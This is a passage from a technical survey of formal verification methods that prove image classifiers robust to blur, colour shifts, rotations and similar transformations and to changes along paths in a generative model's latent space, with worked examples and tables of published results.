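A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, and the operation is a convolution. Convolution is linear in the kernel as well as in the image. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use this to turn blurring into a layer with one input. They write the kernel as K = A·z + B, where the strength z runs from 0 to 1. For an image I, the blurred image is

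I ∗ K = (I ∗ A)·z + I ∗ B

A program computes the two convolutions on the right once. The first gives the new layer's weights, and the second gives its biases.

At z = 0 the kernel leaves the image unchanged, and at z = 1 it applies the full effect. In a 3 × 3 kernel for motion blur along a 45-degree diagonal, the centre weight falls from 1 to ⅓ while the two weights at the ends of the diagonal rise from 0 to ⅓. The weights always add up to 1, which preserves the image's overall brightness.

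For the three-pixel image, let the full blur average each pixel with its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels at the edges. It turns (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) into about (0.3, 0.533, 0.767). The images in between are

(0.2 + 0.1z, 0.5 + 0.033z, 0.9 − 0.133z)

and the score is y = 0.1 − 0.1z. It stays positive at every strength below 1 and reaches zero at full blur. For strengths up to 0.8 the minimum is 0.02, but separate pixel ranges give −0.06 and prove nothing. ExactLine could also handle such a segment directly if the network is piecewise linear.

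Brückner and Lomuscio instead used Venus, a verifier that splits the range of z. They tested box blur (a plain average), sharpening and motion blur in four directions. The table gives the number of images proved safe with the largest kernel, 9 × 9. The digit classifiers are small fully connected networks, and ResNet18 classifies photographs and has 11.7 million parameters.

| Change | Digits, strength up to 0.2 (of 45) | Digits, up to 1 (of 45) | ResNet18, up to 0.2 (of 50) | ResNet18, up to 1 (of 50) |
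|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 44 | 9 | 46 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 45 | 43 | 46 | 40 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 44 | 26 | 45 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 44 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 44 | 36 | 46 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 42 | 13 | 45 | 21 |

Venus found a counterexample for every remaining image, and no query in these experiments reached the 30-minute limit. The low numbers at full strength are therefore due to real failures of the networks rather than loose bounds. The digit classifiers were much more sensitive to diagonal motion than to motion at 90 degrees, a difference that would not show in an average over all directions.

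For comparison, Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented an earlier method that covers every kernel with weights between 0 and 1. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. On the three-pixel image, this gives a lowest score of −1.1. The method proved nothing on any of their four benchmarks, even with 3 × 3 kernels. However, the property it checks is much stronger, and its counterexamples need not correspond to any kernel.

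The kernel at strength z is (1 − z) times the identity kernel plus z times the full blur kernel, so it blends the sharp photograph with its blurred copy. At z = 0.5 the result resembles a double exposure, whereas a camera that shook half as far would produce a smear half as long. Gradually widening a Gaussian blur traces a curve, because the kernel's weights depend nonlinearly on the width. A proof for the segment traced by varying z does not cover the shorter smear or the images along this curve.

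*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) varies the kernel's width instead. Widths are whole numbers no larger than the image, so a program can try them all. A 32 × 32 image needs 31 runs of the network, one for each width from 2 to 32. These runs check every case for a plain average or a median filter, but they don't cover continuous changes in strength.

Real photographs can also contain noise unrelated to the blur. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* proposes verifying robustness to convolutional distortions and independent pixel noise together, which makes the input set a tube around the blur family.

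### Colour

Hue, saturation and lightness are coordinates for colour that match everyday descriptions better than amounts of red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel. On a scale where the full circle has length 6, the red channel of a fully saturated colour of medium lightness is

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

and similar formulas give green and blue. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), moves in a straight line to yellow, (1, 1, 0), at h = 1, then turns a corner and moves to green, (0, 1, 0), at h = 2. The midpoint between red and green is (0.5, 0.5, 0), a dark olive that no change of hue produces from red. In a photograph, pixels start at different hues and turn their corners at different times, so the whole image follows a chain with many bends.

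Changing the saturation only moves each channel towards or away from the pixel's lightness, which is affine until the saturation reaches 0 or 1. As lightness increases, the spread between a pixel's channels grows until medium lightness and then shrinks, which adds another bend. Mohapatra and colleagues write all three transformations with ReLUs.

They measured how far each parameter could move before the verifier failed to prove the classification safe. The table shows average ranges for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The first column gives the range when the change is converted into a norm ball with one radius for all pixels, and the second gives the range when each pixel has its own radius. The last column is the smallest harmful change that a grid search found, so no method could prove a larger range.

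| Change | One radius | Radius per pixel | New layers | New layers with input splitting | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (degrees) | 0.4 | 2.8 | 23.7 | 107.6 | 117.8 |
| Saturation (scale 0 to 1) | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness (scale 0 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

With splitting, the proved ranges reach at least 90% of the grid-search values, so a better verifier could add little. The ranges come from 200 test images, each with one randomly chosen wrong class as the target. They could be shorter if the verifier had to rule out every wrong class.

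The improvement also depends on the baseline. Across all the networks in this experiment, the new layers alone extended the proved range by a factor of about 40 to 110 compared with a single radius. This is somewhat less than the two to three orders of magnitude given in the paper's summary, a figure that better fits the results with splitting. Compared with a separate radius for each pixel, the factor for the new layers alone was roughly 8 to 47.

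### Detecting wildfires from the air

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) uses both an exact layer and an approximate one to verify part of an airborne wildfire detector that the company Elbit Systems developed. The network has about 92,000 parameters and compares two infrared frames of 25 × 25 pixels, an earlier one without a fire and the current one. It returns a confidence score, and the system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold.

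The first property is that amplifying a fire's signal should never make the network less confident than it was with the original signal. Refaeli and colleagues take a real background b, add a fire pattern t to the second frame and multiply the pattern by an intensity s between 1 (the original signal) and 2. The layer b + s·t has one input, s, and produces a straight segment of images. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each, proving the property in 1,134 and finding counterexamples in the other 877.

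A counterexample isn't necessarily a missed fire, because the confidence may fall but stay above the alert threshold. The reported counts don't distinguish tiny drops from large ones. A proof allows the confidence to rise and then partly fall, as long as it stays above its starting value. The property has no margin at s = 1, where the two sides are equal by definition, so rounding could affect results near that end.

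The second property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The pattern depends on the fire's position within the central pixel (two parameters), a blur width that varies between individual sensors, and the fire's intensity. The score should stay above the alert threshold for every combination of these values within set limits.

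The sensor's manufacturer provides a simulation-based function that computes this patch, but it contains operations that current verifiers handle poorly. Refaeli and colleagues trained a network with about 18,500 parameters to imitate the function. They placed this network in front of the detector, with a fixed layer in between that adds the patch to the background.

| Result for the blur property | Backgrounds | Mean time |
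|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 8,014 seconds |
| Counterexample found | 212 | 43.5 seconds |
| Undecided after four hours | 1,251 | – |

These counts add up to 2,011, although the description of the set-up gives 1,698 backgrounds. The paper's average of 2,188 seconds counts each timeout as zero. Counting each as four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds (just over three hours) per query on one graphics processor. Moving from one parameter to four therefore made the problem much harder, even though the detector was the same. The blur network's extra layers may also have contributed.

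### What a proof with an approximate layer covers

The 548 proofs cover the patches that the trained network generates, but not the slightly different patches that the manufacturer's function produces. Refaeli and colleagues argue that the imitation error is negligible in practice because it was below the sensor's noise floor on both training data and held-out samples.

This is good evidence that the blur network is accurate, but it leaves two gaps in the proof. The error could be larger between the held-out samples. Even an error smaller than the noise can change the detector's answer, unless someone has proved that the detector tolerates noise of that size.

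The three-pixel blur shows how the second gap can matter. For strengths up to 0.8, the score was at least 0.02. If a trained network imitated the blur with an error of up to δ in each pixel, the score could change by up to 4δ, because the middle pixel counts twice. The proof would hold for the true blur only if δ were below 0.005. An error of 0.01 could therefore invalidate the proof, even though it might be invisible in the image.

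Counterexamples are easier to check, because one can put the same four parameters into the manufacturer's function, add the resulting patch to the background and run the detector once.

To account for the imitation error in a proof, one can find a bound δ on it that holds everywhere in the box. The verifier can then add an independent error between −δ and δ to each of the 25 pixels in the patch and prove the property for all such errors. That proof would also cover the manufacturer's function. But the added errors would raise the number of inputs from 4 to 29, and most of the queries with four inputs already run out of time. Finding δ is also a verification problem, and Refaeli and colleagues leave the verification of the blur network to future work.

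## Rotation, scaling and other transformations that move pixels

Rotation, scaling, shearing and translation move the picture across the pixel grid, whereas a change in brightness leaves every pixel in place. As the parameter of one of these movements changes, a given output pixel is computed from different source pixels, so the formula for its value changes too.

Software usually computes the new image backwards. For each output pixel, it applies the inverse transformation to find the point of the original image that lands there. With positions (x, y) measured from the centre, the sampling points are:

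| Transformation | Point to sample |
|---|---|
| Rotation by θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Translation by (a, b) | (x − a, y − b) |
| Scaling by λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shearing by m | (x − my, y) |

The sampling point (u, v) usually falls between source pixels, so the software interpolates. The most common method in this literature is bilinear interpolation:

I(u, v) = Σ pₖₗ · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|)

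The sum is over all source pixels, and pₖₗ is the value of the pixel at (k, l). At most four terms are nonzero, one for each corner of the grid cell that contains the point.

Suppose an image is black except for one white pixel at (2, 0). After a rotation by θ, the output pixel at (2, 0) samples the point (2 cos θ, −2 sin θ). For angles from 0 to 30 degrees its value is

(2 cos θ − 1)(1 − 2 sin θ)

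which falls from 1 to 0.63 at 10 degrees, 0.28 at 20 degrees and 0 at 30 degrees. The sampling point then enters a cell that doesn't have the white pixel as a corner, and the value stays at zero. The pixel's value is therefore a curve with a kink at 30 degrees (and another at 0, where the value peaks).

Between kinks, every pixel of a rotated image is a weighted sum of 1, cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The exact method for curves could in principle handle each stretch between kinks, but the number of kinks makes this difficult, since each pixel has its own. Shearing is simpler because the sampling point stays on its row of the grid, so the pixel is piecewise linear in the shear factor m. Pixels are also piecewise linear under a purely horizontal or vertical shift, so ExactLine could analyse both shears and these shifts.

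### Rounding to the nearest pixel

VeriVis, the tool from *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, is one of the earliest approaches. It gives each output pixel the value of the source pixel nearest to its sampling point, without interpolating. That value can change only when the point crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns of pixels, so rotating an image can produce only finitely many results.

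In a 3 × 3 image, the sampling points of the corner pixels cross such lines at rotations of about 24.3 and 65.7 degrees, and those of the middle pixels on each side cross at 30 and 60 degrees. A rotation of less than 24.3 degrees therefore changes nothing, and a full turn produces at most 16 different images. Running the network on all 16 is enough to decide the property for every angle.

For an image with n pixels, the number of cases grows at most in proportion to n for translation, n² for rotation and scaling, and n³ for shearing in two directions. Rotating a 299 × 299 image by up to 2 degrees either way requires at most 95,496 runs of the network. VeriVis doesn't need access to the network's weights, so its developers could also test commercial image-recognition services. Across 15 vision systems and 12 kinds of transformation, VeriVis proved the property for an average of 31.7% of the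 test images.

These proofs hold only for nearest-pixel resampling. Under bilinear interpolation, the image changes continuously with the angle, with kinks at the angles where a sampling point crosses a line through the pixel centres. These lines are as closely spaced as the halfway lines, so rotating a 299 × 299 image by a few degrees should produce tens of thousands of kinks.

### Boxes around small ranges of angles

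Singh and colleagues verified an interpolated rotation by enclosing the rotated images in boxes. They used interval arithmetic to run the rotation program on a whole range of angles, which gave a lower and upper bound for each pixel, and then applied DeepPoly to the resulting box.

Interval arithmetic alone gives poor bounds here. If two neighbouring pixels both have the value 0.5, any interpolation (1 − u)·0.5 + u·0.5 between them is also 0.5. But when u ranges over [0, 1], each term ranges over [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic gives the sum a range of [0, 1]. Singh and colleagues corrected for this with a second bound, based on the fact that a weighted average stays within the range of the values it averages.

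Their test image was a handwritten 3, and the network had 610 hidden neurons. The property covered every rotation angle from −45 to 65 degrees, and each pixel could also change by up to 0.001 before the rotation. They divided the range of angles into batches and ran DeepPoly once per batch. Within a batch, they could divide the angles further, compute a box for each part, and take the smallest box that contained all of those boxes.

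| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The second attempt computed quite precise pixel ranges but failed because even a precise box around all the rotations contains many images that aren't rotations of the 3. The third failed because the interval arithmetic was too loose, even though each batch covered only half a degree. The proof needed both kinds of splitting and took about eight minutes for one digit. According to Singh and colleagues, nobody had verified robustness to rotations with interpolation before.

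### Lines instead of boxes

A box discards the link between the pixels and the angle θ. DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) keeps part of this link by bounding each pixel between two linear functions of θ. A verifier that uses linear bounds can then substitute backwards through the network to the pixels, and from there to θ.

DeepG finds a pixel's lower line in three steps:

1. It samples some angles, computes the pixel's value at each, and uses linear programming to find the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
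2. The line may still rise above the pixel's true value between samples, so DeepG computes an upper limit on the worst violation.
3. It lowers the line by that amount, which makes the bound sound at every angle.

The upper line works the same way in reverse.

If a pixel's value is p(θ) = 0.2 + 0.6θ² for θ between 0 and 1, the line 0.2 + 0.6θ is a valid upper bound because it meets the curve at both ends and lies above it in between. A lower line fitted to samples at only the two end points is also 0.2 + 0.6θ. It exceeds the pixel's value by 0.6θ − 0.6θ², which peaks at 0.15 when θ = 0.5. Lowering the line by 0.15 gives the sound lower bound 0.05 + 0.6θ.

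Sparse sampling does no harm here, because the lowered line touches the curve at θ = 0.5 and no other valid lower line has a smaller average gap. In general, though, the slope depends on the samples. Balunović and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the bounds come within a user-set tolerance of the best possible ones as the number of samples grows.

The second step needs a guaranteed upper bound on the violation. Sampling can't provide one, so DeepG derives it from a limit on the violation's slope. In the example, the slope is 0.6 − 1.2θ, which stays between −0.6 and 0.6. The violation at the centre is 0.15, and no point is more than 0.5 away, so the violation is at most 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.45. After one split, each half has a violation of 0.1125 at its centre and a half-width of 0.25, so the bound falls to 0.2625. DeepG keeps splitting the part with the highest bound until the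 remaining uncertainty is within the tolerance.

It can also use the sign of the slope to locate the maximum. On the left half, the slope is never negative, so the maximum is exactly 0.15, at the right end (θ = 0.5). The right half has the same maximum by symmetry, so one split is enough to find the exact answer.

This procedure needs only a limit on the slope, so it works across kinks, where the chord bound Mh²/8 does not. On this smooth pixel, both give 0.15, with M = 1.2 and h = 1 in the chord bound.

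Splitting the range of θ at 0.5 and using separate lines for each half shrinks the gap between the upper and lower lines from 0.15 to 0.0375 on each half. But around a kink, halving the range may only halve the gap.

In an example from Balunović and colleagues, five samples of a digit rotated between 0 and 45 degrees produced the line 1.07 − 0.90θ, with θ in radians. Lowering the line by the computed violation of 0.08 and the tolerance of 0.02 gave the sound bound 0.97 − 0.90θ.

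When several transformations are applied together, the bounding lines become planes over the parameters of all the transformations. DeepG treats the whole sequence as a single function, whereas a verifier that relaxes each operation separately loses precision at every step. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that can be verified with DeepG and with interval bounds on the pixels.

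| Images | Transformation | Interval bounds | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Rotation ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Digits | Translation ±2 pixels in each direction | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Digits | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Clothing | Scaling ±20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

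For the CIFAR-10 rotations, an attack found misclassified versions of another 10.8% of the images. Only about 1.4% remained undecided, so a better verifier could prove at most that many more. In the four-parameter case, the attack found no failures, but DeepG left two thirds of the images unproved.

### Several lines per pixel

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bound each pixel with several lines below and several above. The lower bound at each angle is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. They fit the lines to different parts of the parameter range, but every line must be valid over the whole range, so the verifier needs only one run. Input splitting needs one run per part.

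For the pixel 0.2 + 0.6θ², the lower lines 0.1625 + 0.3θ and −0.1375 + 0.9θ touch the curve at θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75. Using both reduces the average distance between the upper and lower bounds from 0.15 to 0.1125. More lower lines would bring the distance closer to 0.1 but never below it, because the straight upper line cannot be improved. This is the convex-hull obstacle again, since the bounds always enclose a convex region in θ and the pixel value. Splitting the range once reduces the average distance to 0.0375.

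Batten and colleagues tested two lines per side on 50 images of digits, running the complete verifier Venus once for the whole range with a time limit of 30 minutes. On a convolutional network, the share of images verified rose from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, from 18% to 50% for shearing, from 0% to 10% for scaling and from 0% to 32% for translation.

On two of the 2019 benchmarks, where they split the range, the extra lines mattered less:

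| Benchmark | DeepG | One line per side, Venus | Two lines per side, Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the stronger verifier, as Batten and colleagues acknowledge. The extra lines also reduced the running time, from 37.9 to 28.3 seconds on the digits and from 239.5 to 204.9 seconds on CIFAR-10.

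Some of the counterexamples in these experiments may not be real transformed images. For shearing on the smallest network, the single lines led to counterexamples for 80% of the images, yet the tighter bounds proved 26% of the images safe. If both runs used the same 50 digits, at least three images were in both groups, so their counterexamples came from the enlarged set and weren't sheared digits.

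### Faster bounds on a graphics processor

DeepG's main weakness was its running time. It solves a linear program for each pixel and then refines the violation bound one split at a time. Super-DeepG, the tool presented in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), replaces both steps with calculations that a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once.

In the new first step, Super-DeepG uses the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could be raised. It tries each sample in turn and directly computes which slopes keep a line through that sample below the others. In the worked example with samples at 0, 0.5 and 1, a line through the middle sample stays below the other two if its slope is between 0.3 and 0.9. Super-DeepG picks the best slope for each sample and then the best line overall, which gives the same average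 gap as the linear program. Ten samples per range were generally enough.

To bound the violation, Super-DeepG divides the range into equal cells in advance. In the worked example, ten cells and a single slope limit of 0.6 give a bound of 0.1485 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.1785. Using a separate slope limit for each cell lowers this to 0.1545, close to the true 0.15. The method evaluates more cells than DeepG's adaptive search, but it doesn't need the result from one cell to choose the next.

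The tool supplies the bounds as a layer in front of the network, as with brightness and blur, and CROWN or a faster variant handles the rest of the verification. Cohen and colleagues used the networks from the DeepG experiments, so most of the methods can be compared on the same two tasks. The table also includes FGV, a 2022 verifier that relaxes each operation in the transformation separately and compensates for its loose bounds by splitting the range into tiny parts. The interval results are the 2019 percentages converted to numbers of images.

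| Method | Digits ±30°, proved (of 98) | Seconds per image | CIFAR-10 ±10°, proved (of 74) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 7 | – | 21 | – |
| FGV | 70 | 2.8 | 23 | 44 |
| DeepG, 6° parts | 86 | 48 | – | – |
| Two lines per side, 6° parts | 91 | 28 | – | – |
| DeepG, 1° parts | 98 | 211 | 65 | 2,390 |
| Super-DeepG, 1° parts | 98 | 0.40 | 65 | 1.9 |

When the rotation range was split into one-degree parts, DeepG's original bounds were already tight enough to prove every correctly classified digit safe. Better bounds for wide ranges helped less than making narrow ranges faster to verify. The speed-up of more than 500 times on the digits overstates the algorithmic gain, because Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor, while DeepG ran on an older 20-core processor and was slower than its developers had originally reported. Batten and colleagues measured the time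 for two lines per side on their own machine.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network had no special training for geometric changes and classified 59 of the first 100 test images correctly. Super-DeepG proved 18 of them safe for rotations of up to 5 degrees, in 3.7 seconds per image. It proved 36 safe for scaling and 48 for shearing, both by up to 2%. FGV proved nearly as many safe for scaling and shearing, but only 10 for rotation before it ran out of memory.

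These are still small classifiers. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, ultimately want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. That would require extending the method to object detection, which they leave to future work.

### Training a network for geometric proofs

FGV's developers also designed a training method for it, certified geometric training (CGT), and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. CGT produces networks that FGV's simple bounds can handle. On a CGT network for digits, FGV proved 94.2% of 10,000 images safe for rotations up to 30 degrees, taking 0.002 seconds per image. Super-DeepG proved a similar share safe but took 0.17 seconds per image. On the CGT network for CIFAR-10, both tools proved about 63% of images safe for rotations up to 10 degrees and took about a second per image.

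FGV's results depend heavily on this training. The networks in the table above were trained on adversarial examples instead, and FGV never verified more than 23 images on the CIFAR-10 one. Shrinking the parts from 0.00002 to 0.000002 degrees raised the time from 44 to 443 seconds but verified no more images. In exact arithmetic, small enough parts should let FGV verify every image that is safe by some margin, so rounding errors may be why the count stopped at 23.

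Geometric training doesn't clearly make a network more robust when the verifier is precise. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG proved 63% of images safe for the CGT network and 65% for the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet, the CGT network for rotation classified 26% of images correctly, and Super-DeepG proved 13% safe for rotations of up to 5 degrees. For the network without geometric training, those figures were 59% and 18%. These comparisons are rough because Cohen and colleagues used 10,000 test images for the CGT networks and 100 for the others. CGT's clearest advantage is that it makes very fast proofs possible.

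### Interpolation and borders

A proof about rotation covers only the images that one resampling rule produces. Singh and colleagues' program weights each nearby pixel by 1 minus its distance from the sampling point, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This differs from bilinear interpolation. Suppose the sampling point is a quarter of a pixel from a white pixel both horizontally and vertically, and the other three corners of the cell are black. Their rule gives 0.61, while bilinear interpolation gives 0.56. A difference of this size could matter near a decision boundary, so a proof for one rule doesn't carry over to the other.

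The rules also differ at the edge of the image. Cohen and colleagues' formula treats everything outside the original image as black, so a sampling point half a pixel beyond an edge pixel of value 0.8 gives 0.4. Singh and colleagues' program averages only the pixels inside the image, so it returns 0.8. As the point moves further out, the program's value stays at 0.8 until the distance reaches a full pixel, then jumps to zero. Because of this jump, the slope of the pixel's value has no finite limit, so DeepG's method would not work with this border rule.

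When a photograph rotates, Cohen and colleagues' rule turns its corners black, whereas a tilted camera would capture more of the scene there. A proof for the black-cornered images therefore doesn't cover the photographs a tilted camera would take. The choice of rule hardly affects handwritten digits, which already have black margins.

Rounding creates a smaller mismatch. If the deployed software stores the rotated image with 256 brightness levels, each pixel can differ from the formula's value by up to half a level, or about 0.002. The proof can allow for this by letting every pixel vary independently by up to that amount.

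Networks that take point clouds as input need no resampling. A point cloud is a list of three-dimensional positions, for example from a laser scanner, and a rotation by an angle θ moves each point along an arc. Each network input is then a weighted sum of 1, cos θ and sin θ, so it varies smoothly with θ, and there is no image border to handle.

### Objects and cameras that move

Individual objects in a robot's camera images usually move while the background stays still. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* gives each object its own transformation to verify controllers that act on such images.

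Each object has a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers the picture, 0 where it doesn't and in between along its edges. With one object, a pixel of the combined image is

(1 − α) · background + α · object

The transformation moves both the mask and the object's colours, so the second term multiplies two quantities that depend on the same parameters. The method uses DeepG to bound each quantity and CROWN to relax their product. It then passes the bounds on the whole image through the controller and a model of the physics to get a set containing every possible next state. Repeating this gives bounds for later steps.

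The test systems were a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, which has two linked arms. Acrobot's first arm rotates about a fixed point by an angle θ₁. The second rotates by θ₂ and shifts with the end of the first, by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁) if the first arm is r pixels long. The two angles therefore determine all 30,000 values of a 100 × 100 colour image.

The method produced useful bounds several steps ahead for all three. The bounds widened with each step, most noticeably for the second arm. The table shows the time to bound the image.

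| System | 25 × 25 pixels | 50 × 50 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

Larger images also tended to give looser bounds. The cause is unclear because each image size had its own controller, and some controllers may have behaved less predictably. The method needs a model of the physics and a scene that divides into separate objects, so it suits simulators. A guarantee for a real robot would also require showing that the simulated images match those from its camera.

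A moving camera is harder to handle because nearby objects shift more than distant ones. For a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a sideways movement of 10 centimetres shifts an object 2 metres away by 25 pixels and one 20 metres away by 2.5 pixels. No single translation of the image reproduces this, so verification requires information about the scene's geometry.

NNLander-VeriF, an earlier tool, derives constraints on the image directly from a continuous range of camera positions and angles. According to the paper on visual controllers, this gives formal guarantees but allows only a rotation combined with a translation. Other researchers generate the camera's views with a learned model, which can represent richer scenes but leaves the same kind of gap in the proof as the wildfire detector's learned blur network.

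## Paths and regions in the latent space of a generative model

Unlike rotating a flat photograph, turning the head of the person in it can't be done with a formula, because the new view includes parts of the face that the camera never recorded. A generative model can learn changes like this from examples. Its decoder is a network that converts a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. An autoencoder also has an encoder, which converts an image into a code from which the decoder can approximately rebuild the image. Codes between those of two photographs often decode to plausible intermediate images, such as the same head at angles between the original two.

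One can verify a classifier f on these images by putting the decoder G in front of it, as with the layers for brightness and rotation. The input specification is then a segment of codes, e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) with α between 0 and 1, and the verifier analyses f(G(·)) on that segment.

### A straight segment of codes and a bent path of images

A toy decoder shows how the path bends. Its code is a single number z between 0 and 1, and its image has three pixels:

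p₁ = ReLU(1 − 2z),  p₃ = ReLU(2z − 1),  p₂ = 1 − p₁ − p₃

As z rises from 0 to 1, a white dot moves from the left pixel to the middle and then to the right. The images (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) don't lie on a straight line, so the path has a corner at z = ½. The average of the first and last images is (½, 0, ½), which shows two grey dots.

Suppose a detector checks for two separate dots by computing min(p₁, p₃). The result is 0 for every image on the path but ½ for the average of the two end images. Because of the convex-hull obstacle, a verifier that encloses the whole path in one convex set must include that average, so it can't rule out two dots. Similarly, averaging two images of a turning head overlays two poses.

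ExactLine could analyse the joined network exactly if both parts are piecewise linear, but decoders tend to produce a very large number of pieces. Mirman and colleagues call this number a model's "generative resolution" and expect it to be higher for better decoders. Exact analysis would therefore tend to require more computation as the decoder improves.

### Merging short pieces into boxes

ApproxLine uses fewer computing resources by replacing runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes, which it passes through the later layers with interval arithmetic. The result is exact if ApproxLine replaces no segments, and the method becomes interval analysis if a box replaces the initial segment.

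ApproxLine can also record a weight for each piece, the share of the original codes that the piece represents. When it cuts a segment, it divides the weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts. The network up to the current layer is affine on each segment, so codes spread evenly over the original segment stay evenly spread along each piece. When a box replaces several segments, ApproxLine records their total weight but not how it is distributed inside the box.

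Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of two-pixel images that runs through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier's ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero, which cuts the first and third segments in half:

| Piece after the ReLU | Weight |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
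| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

The first five pieces are short and close together, so ApproxLine merges them into one box with corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5) and weight 0.6. It now stores four points, two for the box and two for the remaining segment.

The last layer turns a point (x, y) into two class scores, 0.5x + 0.5y and x − 0.25y. In the box, the first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.5, so the first class scores higher everywhere and the box's full weight of 0.6 counts as proved. On the remaining segment, the first score is 2.875 above the second at the start and 0.25 below it at the end, and the two are equal 92% of the way along. The first class therefore scores higher on exactly 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.968 of the path, so merging did not reduce precision.

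Merging all six pieces would have produced a box from (0, 2) to (3.5, 4.5). The first score would then have ranged over [1, 4] and the second over [−1.125, 3], so the verifier could only have bounded the share between 0 and 1.

In general, the lower bound is the acceptable share of the segments plus the weight of every box that lies entirely in the acceptable set. The upper bound also includes the weight of boxes that only partly overlap that set, so the gap between the bounds is the total weight of these undecided boxes.

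These shares are measured over the codes and may not match the change a viewer sees. If the head makes half its turn in a tenth of the segment, that half counts for only a tenth of the total. Even when the share is 1, the property can still fail at an isolated point, since a single point has no weight. To prove a property for the entire path, ApproxLine ignores the weights and checks that every piece is acceptable.

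Before each convolutional layer, ApproxLine goes through every chain with more than 1,000 points and boxes segments in order until it reaches one above a chosen length percentile or the group reaches a set size. It then merges those boxes, skips one segment and starts again. If the graphics processor runs out of memory, ApproxLine restarts with coarser settings.

### Faces, head turns and moustaches

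Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The decoder had 74,128 neurons and produced 64 × 64 pixel images. A second network, with 24,676 neurons, detected the attributes. For 100 pairs of faces with matching labels, they measured the average share of the path on which each attribute kept its initial value.

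ApproxLine computed bounds on this average in under 30 seconds, and they were less than 0.002 apart. A fast method based on convex sets failed to prove anything, as the two more precise convex methods had on handwritten digits. The exact version often ran out of memory on the 12-gigabyte graphics processor. It had succeeded on the digits, but the listed layer sizes of those networks total only 14,512 and 4,804 neurons.

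The comparison with random sampling is less decisive. Sampling had to produce an interval no wider than 0.002 with 99.99% confidence. For an attribute that is correct on 95% of a path, this takes roughly 700,000 samples, whereas an interval ten times as wide takes about 7,000. Mirman and colleagues recorded the interval [0, 1] whenever a method exceeded 60 seconds, so a sampling run that had nearly finished was treated as if it had found nothing. Sampling would therefore be competitive for someone who needs only a rough estimate, not a proof for the whole path.

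Two other experiments each used a single face. In one, the path ran between the codes of a portrait and its mirror image. Across four autoencoders, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole path. In the other, the path added a moustache by moving the code in a direction computed from 80,000 training images. ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along this path.

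"No beard" was one of the attributes that changed, and it kept its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. These bounds are tight, but they don't identify which network caused the error. The detector may have misclassified the moustache as a beard, or the decoder may have generated a beard along with the moustache.

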